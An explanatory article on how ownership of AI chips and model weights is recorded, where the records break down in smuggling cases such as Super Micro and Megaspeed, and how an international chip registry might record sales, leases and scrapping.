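# Tracking who owns AI chips and model weights when records are incomplete

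## What does it mean to hold AI compute or a model?

Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. To train a large model, a developer networks thousands of accelerators into a cluster. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. Tracking AI compute (computing power) and AI models means finding out, from records and physical evidence, who holds the chips and the weights at a given time and how they acquired them.

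Much of the interest in this subject comes from a contrast that Sastry, Heim and colleagues drew in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) between chips and the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one party's use of them doesn't reduce another's. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a holder can keep from others, and very few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues concluded that chips give governments an unusually good point of intervention, and they listed an international chip registry among the measures governments might consider. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity called tracking chips "not a difficult technical problem", given coordination and incentives. That may well be true of tracking the chips themselves, but it is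 less clearly true of identifying who holds them, because several parties can truthfully claim to have the same chip.

### From the designer to the rented hour

One example of an AI chip is the H100, a data-centre GPU designed by NVIDIA. In 2023 an H100 or its predecessor, the A100, cost between $10,000 and $40,000, according to Asterisk. NVIDIA has the chip made by TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC forms the circuits on silicon wafers and keeps production records by wafer and batch. A packager then cuts up the wafer, mounts the processor with its memory on a base that fits a circuit board, and tests the result. Some foundries do their own packaging, while others leave it to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). By the end of this stage, the individual chip has its own test results and a unique number, which Asterisk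 describes as relatively hard to remove.

Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make such chips when that essay appeared, and regulators can deal with each kind of firm directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, set out extra checks for foundries and OSATs in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a later US rule that makes some of their transfers depend on whether the agency has approved the chip's designer. The records up to this point are about as good as industrial records get.

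NVIDIA then sells the chip to a server maker. Business Today reported that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that computer companies build NVIDIA's chips into complete systems and sell them to data centres and cloud providers. For the H100, that usually means a server with four or eight GPUs. A careful server maker keeps a build record that links each chip's serial number to that of its server. Matching chips to servers later depends heavily on this record, because the paperwork from this point on mostly concerns servers. NVIDIA has an invoice to the server maker, which has a separate invoice to its own buyer.

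That buyer may be a distributor, who keeps a purchase order, an invoice and a delivery note, and may sell to a second distributor. When the server crosses a border, the exporter files a declaration and the importer files a customs entry. These list the class of goods, the quantity, the value and the names of the parties, but ordinarily no serial numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) estimated that one electronic filing in the American export system takes three minutes, which suggests that filings contain little detail.

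The data centre operator installs the server in a rack, records it in an equipment inventory and connects it to the network. If somebody else owns the building, the operator leases the space. Customers rent time on the machine remotely. According to Asterisk, the developer that trains a model and the company that runs the data centre are almost always separate firms. The operator keeps contracts, bills and access logs, which show the account that used a machine and the hours of use. The customer may never learn the serial number of any chip it uses and has little reason to ask.

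NVIDIA knows the chip's number and its first buyer, and the operator knows the server's number and which rack it is in. Linking the two requires the records of every firm in between. Huang called the supply chain "very complicated and very vast". He said NVIDIA requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility once they resell the systems.

The 2025 framework, which the bureau never enforced and has since withdrawn, included a licence exception that called for a count of the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, updated at least every six months. Such a count can reveal that machines are missing, but serial numbers are needed to identify which ones.

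### Five ways to have a chip

Suppose that the papers are all in order and the server is where it should be. "Who has it?" can still mean five things.

Title is the legal right of ownership. Possession is physical custody. Operational control is the power to decide what the machines run, install software, open and close accounts, and switch everything off. Remote access is the ability to run work on the machines over a network without having custody of them. A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a firm named in the records. Beneficial ownership is a fact about a party, while the other four are facts about the chip, so one can ask who ultimately owns or controls the title holder, the landlord, the operator and the customer.

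The Bureau of Industry and Security faced this difficulty when it drafted the framework. It acknowledged that one party may own a data centre while others guard the site, own the computing equipment, protect its accounts and software, or use its computing power. The bureau required the owner of the equipment to apply for the authorisation, and if a different firm operated the equipment, that firm needed an authorisation as well. Elsewhere in the rule, the bureau had to specify that "ultimate consignee", which a shipper might take to mean the delivery address, meant the entity that owns the items.

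A hypothetical cluster of 95 servers with eight H100s each, 760 accelerators in all, shows how the roles can divide. A finance company bought the servers and leases them to an operator, which keeps them in a landlord's hall. An AI developer rents all of the cluster's time, and a parent company in another country owns the developer.

| Sense of "has" | Party in the example | Where the evidence lies |
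|---|---|---|
| Title | Finance company | Purchase invoice, equipment lease |
| Possession | Landlord | Site lease, delivery receipts, visitor log |
| Operational control | Operator | Administrator accounts, equipment inventory |
| Remote access | AI developer | Service contract, bills, access logs |
| Beneficial ownership | Developer's parent company | Company registers, shareholder records |

The landlord's place in this table is open to dispute. Its guards decide who enters the building, but the operator may hold the only key to the cage around the servers, so a court might find that the operator possesses the servers.

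Each of these facts can change without the others changing. If the finance company sells its leases and equipment to a bank, title passes but the servers stay where they are. If the developer gives up its contract and another customer takes its place, the change appears in a new service contract and different names in the logs, but not in hardware invoices or customs entries. A sale of the parent company may be recorded only in a foreign company register. If someone secretly removes the servers, possession changes but the finance company's purchase invoice is still accurate.

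Smuggling and remote renting are therefore separate problems, as Business Today notes in its account of the Senate hearing. A smuggler moves the system to a restricted place, while a Chinese company that rents capacity in a foreign data centre uses the same chips without importing any. American rules now cover much more than the movement of goods. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that licences already depended on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the chips were going, before a November 2026 rule extended the controls to remote access above 12 million TPP.

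### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of a chip's speed in US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers by convention count it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, and the product 2 × MacTOPS is therefore normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication.

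Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on the same scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip gets different results at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

For the H100 in the form that goes into large servers, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that NVIDIA describes as doubling the standard speed by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the model. The formula admits only the speed without it. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA puts that at half, which gives 1,979 trillion, and

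1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, since the chip runs at half the speed with twice the bit length. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 chips, close to the estimate of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from the news site TechCrunch. The invented cluster of 760 chips comes to 12,032,320 TPP, just over the threshold, and removing one of its 95 servers would put it just under. Using the advertised 3,958 in the formula by mistake would put the threshold at 379 chips.

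TPP can be summed across chips, so it can be used to set limits for whole countries as well as single buildings. The withdrawn framework set an allocation of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for many countries through the end of 2027. But TPP measures capacity rather than use, so an H100 in an unopened box has the same TPP as one that has run continuously for a year.

### Why weights are different

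A chip can be in only one place at a time, and most methods of tracking property rely on that. If 760 accelerators leave a hall, an inspector with an inventory can discover that they are missing.

Suppose an employee of an AI developer copies the company's model weights to a portable drive. The company's own file is intact and its service runs as before, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. But there are now two holders, and either can make more copies. Because the number of holders can grow without any transfer, a chain of title (the sequence of transfers linking the present holder to the first owner) may have no entry for most of the copies in existence.

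The Bureau of Industry and Security included a strict control on model weights in the 2025 framework partly because weights are easy to copy. The bureau reasoned that basic computer equipment can store, copy and send them. A terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep full use of the model permanently, and after even one diversion it would be difficult to prevent further spread. The control covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau intended to presume against granting licences for most destinations. Holland & Knight report that the control disappeared with the rest of the framework in November 2026, but the reasoning about copying does not depend on the rule.

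The five senses of holding also apply to weights, with some adjustment. Title depends on intellectual property rights and contracts. Possession means having a usable copy, and any number of people may have one at once. Whoever runs the servers where a copy is loaded has operational control of that copy, and any of these parties may have a separate beneficial owner. Remote access is the usual commercial arrangement, in which customers send requests to the model through a programming interface while the weights stay with the developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a list of everyone who possesses them would be very long and not very informative. It may still be important to know which later models were derived from them.

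Remote access to chips can also give a customer possession of weights. A customer that rents a cluster for a training run never has custody of the chips, but it receives the trained model and can send it abroad as a file. The bureau listed this case among its "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to make enquiries. A cloud provider that trained a controlled model for certain foreign-owned customers was to ask whether they meant to export it.

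Large models take a lot of hardware to run. Chip records can therefore narrow down who could use a stolen model at scale, but they cannot show who has a copy.

### Who asks, and for which fact

A lender that takes a cluster as security needs to know who holds title to it, and so does a firm that buys used servers. Even working machines are of little use to them if the borrower or seller does not own them. When servers are stolen, the owner's title is not in serious doubt, but the owner urgently needs to know about possession, meaning where the machines are now.

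States that had agreed to limit AI training and wanted to verify one another's compliance would care most about operational control, because whoever directs a cluster decides whether it trains a forbidden model. The shareholders of the finance company that bought the cluster have little influence on that decision. These states would also need to know the total amount of compute, because accurate records of declared clusters are of limited value if there are also undeclared ones.

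Export-control agencies have traditionally focused on where the hardware is. The ultimate-parent test has made beneficial ownership just as important, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to ask about remote access too. Shipping papers contain little information about ownership or remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.

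Like the owner of stolen servers, a developer whose weights have leaked wants to know where its property is now. The owner can stop looking after finding every server, but the developer may find some copies of the weights and still not know how many exist.

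## Where do ownership records break down?

Most of the documented gaps in chip records come from smuggling cases, because someone had a reason to follow those servers past the first sale. This skews the sample, since careless record-keeping alone doesn't lead to a criminal inquiry. The smuggled servers usually had an invoice, and often a signed promise about where they would run, but the papers either stopped too early or contained something untrue.

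### The papers stop at the first buyer

In December 2026 Jensen Huang conceded to the US Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA's chips into China. "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. If NVIDIA sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, then Huang's description roughly fits the company that buys from the distributor, two sales after NVIDIA's.

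NVIDIA's published accounts assign revenue to the place where the company bills the customer, so they don't show where the chips go. Singapore's share of revenue rose from 8.5% in fiscal 2024 to 18.14% in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. NVIDIA said that most of the Singapore transactions involved goods bound for places other than China, but outsiders can't check that from the revenue figures.

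Ownership records can break down after the first sale, as they did for a server rack with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte Technology, the Taiwanese company that had assembled the rack, looked up the serial numbers. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had shipped it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit, with the required export permits and an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation but has not named it. Financing documents connect the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but they do not identify the Malaysian buyer. No public record shows what happened to the rack between the first sale and its discovery in Shanghai.

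Malaysia's trade minister urged NVIDIA to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them, which suggests that the government has no list of its own. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that companies can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 have needed one to re-export high-performance American chips. Customs officers therefore have permits for the chips that honest exporters declare, but no import permits to compare them with.

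### Chips disappear into boards and servers

Gigabyte's trace worked because the rack was still recognisable as the one it had sold. Once a reseller splits up such a system, the rack's serial number is little help in finding the 72 chips unless somebody kept the build record and can read the number on each chip.

AI chips are often sold by the board or server. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. In one order, which The Wire China found in the court documents, Hsu agreed to buy 300 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $55.6 million. A baseboard is the circuit board that carries the GPUs in a large server. Each of these held eight GPUs,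 for a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. An invoice that lists each board would have 300 entries, while a register of the chips would need 2,400.

The labels were unreliable too. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, summarises charging documents in which prosecutors allege that the wider smuggling network put a nonexistent brand on NVIDIA's chips and declared them as generic computer parts. If so, a customs officer searching the declarations for NVIDIA hardware would have missed them. The Justice Department gives $160 million as the value of everything Hsu and others exported or tried to export. GZERO Media applies that figure to the relabelled shipments, but they may be only part of the total.

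### The buyer on the invoice is a front

Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company, a registered firm with little or no business of its own. Lenovo had a purchase order from a real company and received a real deposit, but the order did not show whose money it was. According to the court documents, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount. The Wire China had to use regulatory filings by one of Fortune Global's suppliers to trace ownership further. Those filings described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. The records of a hardware sale would not normally include the buyer's incoming bank transfers or a third company's filings.

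A front company can also be a very large customer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Company-1 then allegedly had them repackaged and sent on to China. Super Micro had purchase orders, payments and documents that presented Company-1 as the end user, but no true record of the customers in China.

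Press reports give very different values for this case because they cite different figures from the indictment. GZERO Media reports $510 million, while The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports about $2.5 billion. The larger figure is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The smaller is the minimum value of the servers assembled in the United States that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If the allegations are right, the total value of the diverted servers is between the two.

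Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

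Singaporean prosecutors are dealing with a chain of resales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, two companies bought 917 servers with restricted NVIDIA hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors, who had charged Aperia in July, allege that the buyers had reason to connect the servers with criminal activity by Aperia. Each transaction presumably had an invoice, but even a complete set of invoices would not establish that Aperia had obtained the servers honestly.

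### The end-use statement is false

Sellers of advanced servers ask buyers to declare where the machines will go, because the first buyer may resell them. A Taiwanese case shows how much can depend on that declaration. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager and two Super Micro employees, over a sale of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

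On paper, the conditions of sale were strict. A buyer had to be on NVIDIA's approved list, sign a statement naming the end use and end user, pass a review by both companies and agree not to resell. Orders for eight or more servers also required a site visit, according to the prosecutors' press release as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆*.

UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人* gives the fullest account of what followed. On 8 September 2025 the buyer, a Taiwanese server trader, signed a statement that it was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan. Two days later, staff from NVIDIA and Super Micro visited the data centre where the trader said it had rented space. Prosecutors allege that the trader used a price quotation from the data centre in place of a lease, and concealed that the room could not accommodate 130 servers. A distributor had provided the purchase money, so Super Micro's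 review did not cover the trader's own finances.

The file therefore contained an approval, a signed statement and a completed site visit, but no genuine lease and no true account of the money. According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣*, prosecutors say that the NVIDIA manager knew the quotation was being used in place of a lease, hid this from the company's reviewers and asked for approval before the review was over. GZERO Media reports that companies often leave these checks to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell. In this case, the two Super Micro employees allegedly earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the order.

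Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 were about to leave for Japan when customs officers became suspicious and demanded an export permit. The exporter applied for one with false attachments, and the application was still pending when the case became public. The coast guard had come across the exports by chance while investigating drug smuggling. Super Micro attributes the arrests of its two employees to its own cooperation with the authorities. Under either account, no one found the fraud by checking the end-use statement.

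In October 2026, American prosecutors brought another such case, charging the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

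### The inspector sees part of the stock

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Audits are supposed to catch false statements, but prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have room for all the servers it was buying. They also allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds.

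The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas at the warehouses after the real servers had gone to China. According to KEYT, one auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and received photos and videos of the replicas. The number of replicas would suggest that considerably more than $510 million worth of equipment was missing. GZERO Media puts the 74 Taiwanese servers at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each, and at that price $510 million buys fewer than a thousand servers. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

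The US Commerce Department arranged its own check in December 2025, and the defendants allegedly prepared replicas with labels and serial-number stickers for that one too. An inspector reading a sticker had no independent proof that the machine was the one Super Micro had sold. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the Justice Department published some of the images, but its announcement did not explain what first led investigators to Company-1.

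With Megaspeed, the difficulty was getting access to the equipment. The company bought about $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed blocked some of NVIDIA's efforts to look into the shipments. He said that servers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that NVIDIA got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NVIDIA's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

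NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. GZERO Media gives a different reason: the Commerce Department had asked whether a Megaspeed executive had violated export controls. Both reasons may have played a part. When House members interviewed Huang two days before the Senate hearing, he could not recall or did not know why NVIDIA had stopped the sales, according to the Republican majority's summary in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

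Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating. This is only weak evidence of Megaspeed's innocence, since NVIDIA had not been able to look in all the boxes, and it is not evidence of guilt. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged the company. Singaporean authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix sent chips out of the country, though its prime minister has said there is no evidence that any left. Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to fully inventory its GPUs, but did not disclose how many it owned or which models. Without those details and NVIDIA's sales records, an outsider could not tell whether the inventory was complete.

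How early NVIDIA could have known is also in dispute. NVIDIA says that when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, the firm was not on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign buyers. It also says Megaspeed was not the subject of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer. Gioino points out that Commerce investigators had asked for NVIDIA's records of sales to Megaspeed a month before NVIDIA stopped selling. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, told Huang at the hearing that members of both parties had raised concerns about smuggling, intermediaries and remote access "over the past several months", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Those warnings were general, and because the hearing was in December 2026, they came well after June 2025. The request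 for sales records is better evidence that NVIDIA had some notice. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025, which should show whether BIS sent NVIDIA one about Megaspeed.

### The servers stay and the user changes

Even if every server Megaspeed bought is at its recorded location, someone else may have been using the chips. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. This was not much of a secret, because Megaspeed had named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners", according to GZERO Media. But the rental would appear in Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba, not in the hardware records.

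Servers could also change owners without being moved. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a unit of Alibaba, which called its listing erroneous. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of them. Speedmatrix rents space in these data centres, and if they comply, it will have to move its servers, leave them switched off or sell them in place. A sale in place would transfer ownership without producing a delivery note or a customs entry.

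### Ordinary business has the same effect

Honest companies lose track of chips too, but prosecutors don't document how. In the invented cluster of 760 accelerators, a chip might fail under warranty. The operator sends it back, and the supplier sends a replacement with a different serial number. If the technician forgets to update the inventory, it lists a chip that is in a repair depot and omits one that is running. If one chip in twenty is replaced without an update in a year, 38 entries will be wrong by the end of it. The supplier may also repair a returned chip and send it to another company, and then both companies list the same serial number.

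These errors complicate the search for theft. Checking serial numbers would raise 38 false alarms in this cluster, whereas a simple count would find 760 chips and correctly raise none. But a warehouse full of replicas can also pass a simple count. Repairs inside the building cause a similar but smaller problem. When a technician moves a working board from one server to another, the total stays correct, but the records link its chips to the wrong server.

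Ownership records can become hard to interpret when an operator goes insolvent, because the people who understood them may leave. The administrator who takes over the business may find servers that belong to a finance company in a hall whose landlord is owed rent. If the inventory is out of date, the finance company may have trouble showing which machines it owns. A merger may cause no dispute, but the new company can acquire thousands of servers without a separate invoice for any of them, and the warranties and customs papers still name the old company.

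When servers are scrapped, a recycler may certify a whole pallet as destroyed. If someone had already removed the accelerators and sold them, those chips are recorded as scrap while still in use. The buyer of a second-hand chip may get an invoice that lists only the model and price. Resale can also happen openly. GZERO Media notes that local law allows vendors in China to sell restricted NVIDIA chips, and that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes acquiring them as recently as November 2026. In those cases, the latest buyer is easy to find, but the records of earlier owners are missing.

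## How would a chip registry record a sale?

Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* cites the registries for cars, company shares and nuclear material as precedents for one that would list the owner of every advanced AI chip. Unlike an invoice, a registry entry would be updated each time the chip changed hands, so later buyers would be as easy to look up as the first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such registries as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. It is harder to decide who must report what, and how to detect a failure to report.

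### Two designs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip-owner directory" as part of a scheme for checking that nobody has trained a forbidden AI model. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory and examine logs of what each had been running. The directory would need to be complete, because an owner could otherwise train the model on unlisted chips.

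Tracking would begin before the chip was finished. Silicon wafers, and then the pieces cut from them, would pass from firm to firm, and the last firm to hold any that went missing would be accountable for them. Once a chip reached its final owner, the registry would link its unique number to that owner, who would report any resale or damage. Shavit suggests that a consortium of governments might run the registry, because no single inspecting country can monitor the whole supply chain. If an owner claimed to have lost a large number of chips, the consortium could investigate whether the claim was true.

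*OHGOOD* fills in much of the detail that Shavit leaves out about recording a resale. It proposes an international non-profit, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD), that would record the creation, transfer, rental and destruction of AI chips. Companies would report transfers and rentals promptly, for example within seven days. The non-profit would probably check a company's identity once, when the company opens an account, rather than at every sale. The company would also have to declare its beneficial owners.

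### From manufacture to scrap

Each chip first needs an identifier. *OHGOOD* would start with the makers' existing serial numbers and later use identifiers that are harder to remove or forge. The maker then files the first entry, naming itself as the holder. A chip that the maker leaves out could change hands for years without leaving a visible gap in the registry. To catch such omissions, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have inspectors compare the registry with factory output logs and shipping documents.

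Chips sold before the registry existed would need a different first entry. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Current holders could declare their chips, but the registry should mark these entries as lacking earlier ownership records.

To record a sale, the seller proposes a transfer, listing the serial numbers and naming the buyer. The registry shows the buyer as the holder only after the buyer has checked the delivery and confirmed it. Until then, the chips are in transit and the seller is still responsible for them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed American–Chinese deal on AI under which owners would need government permission to resell chips. Under Plan A, the registry would need approval from the government as well as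 the buyer.

Other events need their own kinds of entry because they change different facts. A lease changes who has or controls the machines, but not who holds title. For cloud rentals, which may last only an hour, *OHGOOD* suggests that customers could authorise the provider to file the entries for them. A relocation may change only the site. A warranty repair usually requires two linked transfers, one for the faulty chip going back and one for its replacement.

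A lost or stolen chip should stay registered to its last holder, with a note of the loss, in case it turns up. The registry should also keep the entries of destroyed chips, because a chip that reappears after its reported destruction is evidence of fraud. *OHGOOD* predicts that owners will rarely report destroying many chips at once, since they can sell their old chips when they upgrade, so such a report might deserve an investigation.

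*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a simpler proposal for reporting possession, transfer and decommissioning. That would cover the main changes in who holds the chips, but a company that moved servers between its own sites might have nothing to report.

Some working chips would also leave the register. *OHGOOD* proposes that the register stop tracking a chip once it was sold to a low-risk owner, such as someone buying one graphics card for video games. The last entry would keep a detail such as the shop's order number. If a high-risk owner later bought the chip, they would have to register it again.

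### What goes into an entry

The registry proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would store each chip's serial number, ownership history, transfers, location and declared use. A registry needs more fields to distinguish title, possession, operational control, remote access and beneficial ownership.

| Field | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Chip serial number | Distinguishes the chip from others of the same model |
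| Model and TPP | Lets officials add up capacity and compare it with a legal limit |
| Board, server and rack numbers | Link the chip to invoices and customs papers |
| Title holder | Tells a buyer or lender whose consent to seek |
| Custodian and site | Tell an inspector where to go and whom to ask |
| Operator and large remote customers, with dates | Show who controlled or used the chip at a given time |
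| Ultimate parent of each party | Helps officials to see through subsidiaries and shell companies |
| Declared end use | Gives an inspector a claim to test |
| Type and date of event, and date of report | Separate a sale from a move, and expose late reporting |
| Confirmations by both parties | Show who vouched for the event |
| Previous entry | Preserves the chain of title |
| Status | Shows whether the chip is in service, in transit, in repair, lost or destroyed |

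A registry needs separate fields for a chip's owner and its site, even when everyone reports honestly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let companies keep ownership of their chips but require them to house the chips in monitored facilities, which other firms might run. The ultimate parent company also matters because, as Holland & Knight explain, the American test of where a parent company is headquartered now applies to a data centre's remote customers as well.

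No single company knows all of this, so each party should report the facts it knows firsthand, and the registry should show who supplied them.

### Why the buyer has to confirm

Shavit's rule that the latest holder is responsible for missing goods also appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), where it applies to finished chips. The rule is meant to give every company in the supply chain a reason to watch for diversion, but it also gives a dishonest seller a reason to get its name off the registry entry.

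Suppose a distributor sells 600 chips to a smuggler but reports selling them to a university that knows nothing about the deal. If the registry records the sale based only on the distributor's report, the university becomes responsible for chips it never received, and the distributor is no longer responsible for them. If the registry requires the buyer to confirm the sale first, the university refuses the unexpected request, and the chips stay under the distributor's name.

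*OHGOOD* therefore treats the buyer's confirmation as the minimum, though it favors having both parties check the details. It also notes that possession is easier to prove than its absence. If each chip contained a cryptographic key, the buyer could show that it had the chips by having them sign a message, but the seller has no comparable way to show that it no longer has them. *OHGOOD* doesn't require this test because a reseller that never unpacks the servers can't run it on every chip.

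Asking the buyer to confirm delivery does little if the buyer is part of the scheme. Company-1, the alleged front in the Super Micro case, would presumably have confirmed every delivery. An identity check might have shown who owned the firm, but not who it was buying for.

### A ledger for 1,000 chips

A hypothetical server maker has 1,040 registered chips: 1,000 in 125 servers with eight chips each, and 40 spares. It sells all the servers to a distributor, who resells 75 of them, with 600 chips, to a cloud operator. Then 40 of the operator's chips fail under warranty, and the server maker exchanges them for its spares. Finally, the operator scraps 10 chips after a coolant leak.

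| After this event | Server maker | Distributor | Operator | Scrapped | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 1,040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Sale of 125 servers | 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Resale of 75 servers | 40 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Replacement of 40 chips | 40 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Scrapping of 10 chips | 40 | 400 | 590 | 10 | 1,040 |

When the server maker swaps 40 working chips for the operator's 40 broken ones under warranty, neither company's total changes, but 80 serial numbers change holder. If the server maker then repairs and sells the returned chips, only a register of serial numbers will show that the operator used to have them.

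Now suppose that the distributor never reports the resale. The operator gets no request to confirm, and the ledger is wrong from then on.

| Holder | Chips in the ledger | Chips actually held |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | 40 | 40 |
| Distributor | 1,000 | 400 |
| Operator | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 1,040 | 1,040 |

The warranty claim reveals the error, which adding up the ledger would miss because the total is right. The server maker scans the 40 faulty chips and finds that they are still registered to the distributor, while the operator who sent them has no registered chips at all. If the registry links chips to servers, those 40 serial numbers identify between five and 40 of the 75 missing servers. That is reason enough to ask the distributor where the rest are.

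A careful distributor could prevent this by handling its customers' warranty claims itself. It would return the faulty chips in its own name and pass the spares on to the operator, so the ledger would remain consistent but wrong. The next chance to catch the error would be when the operator reported 10 scrapped chips, because the registry would reject a report from a company that wasn't the registered holder. If the operator is hiding too and reports nothing, the error may last until an inspector visits the distributor and finds 400 chips instead of 1,000.

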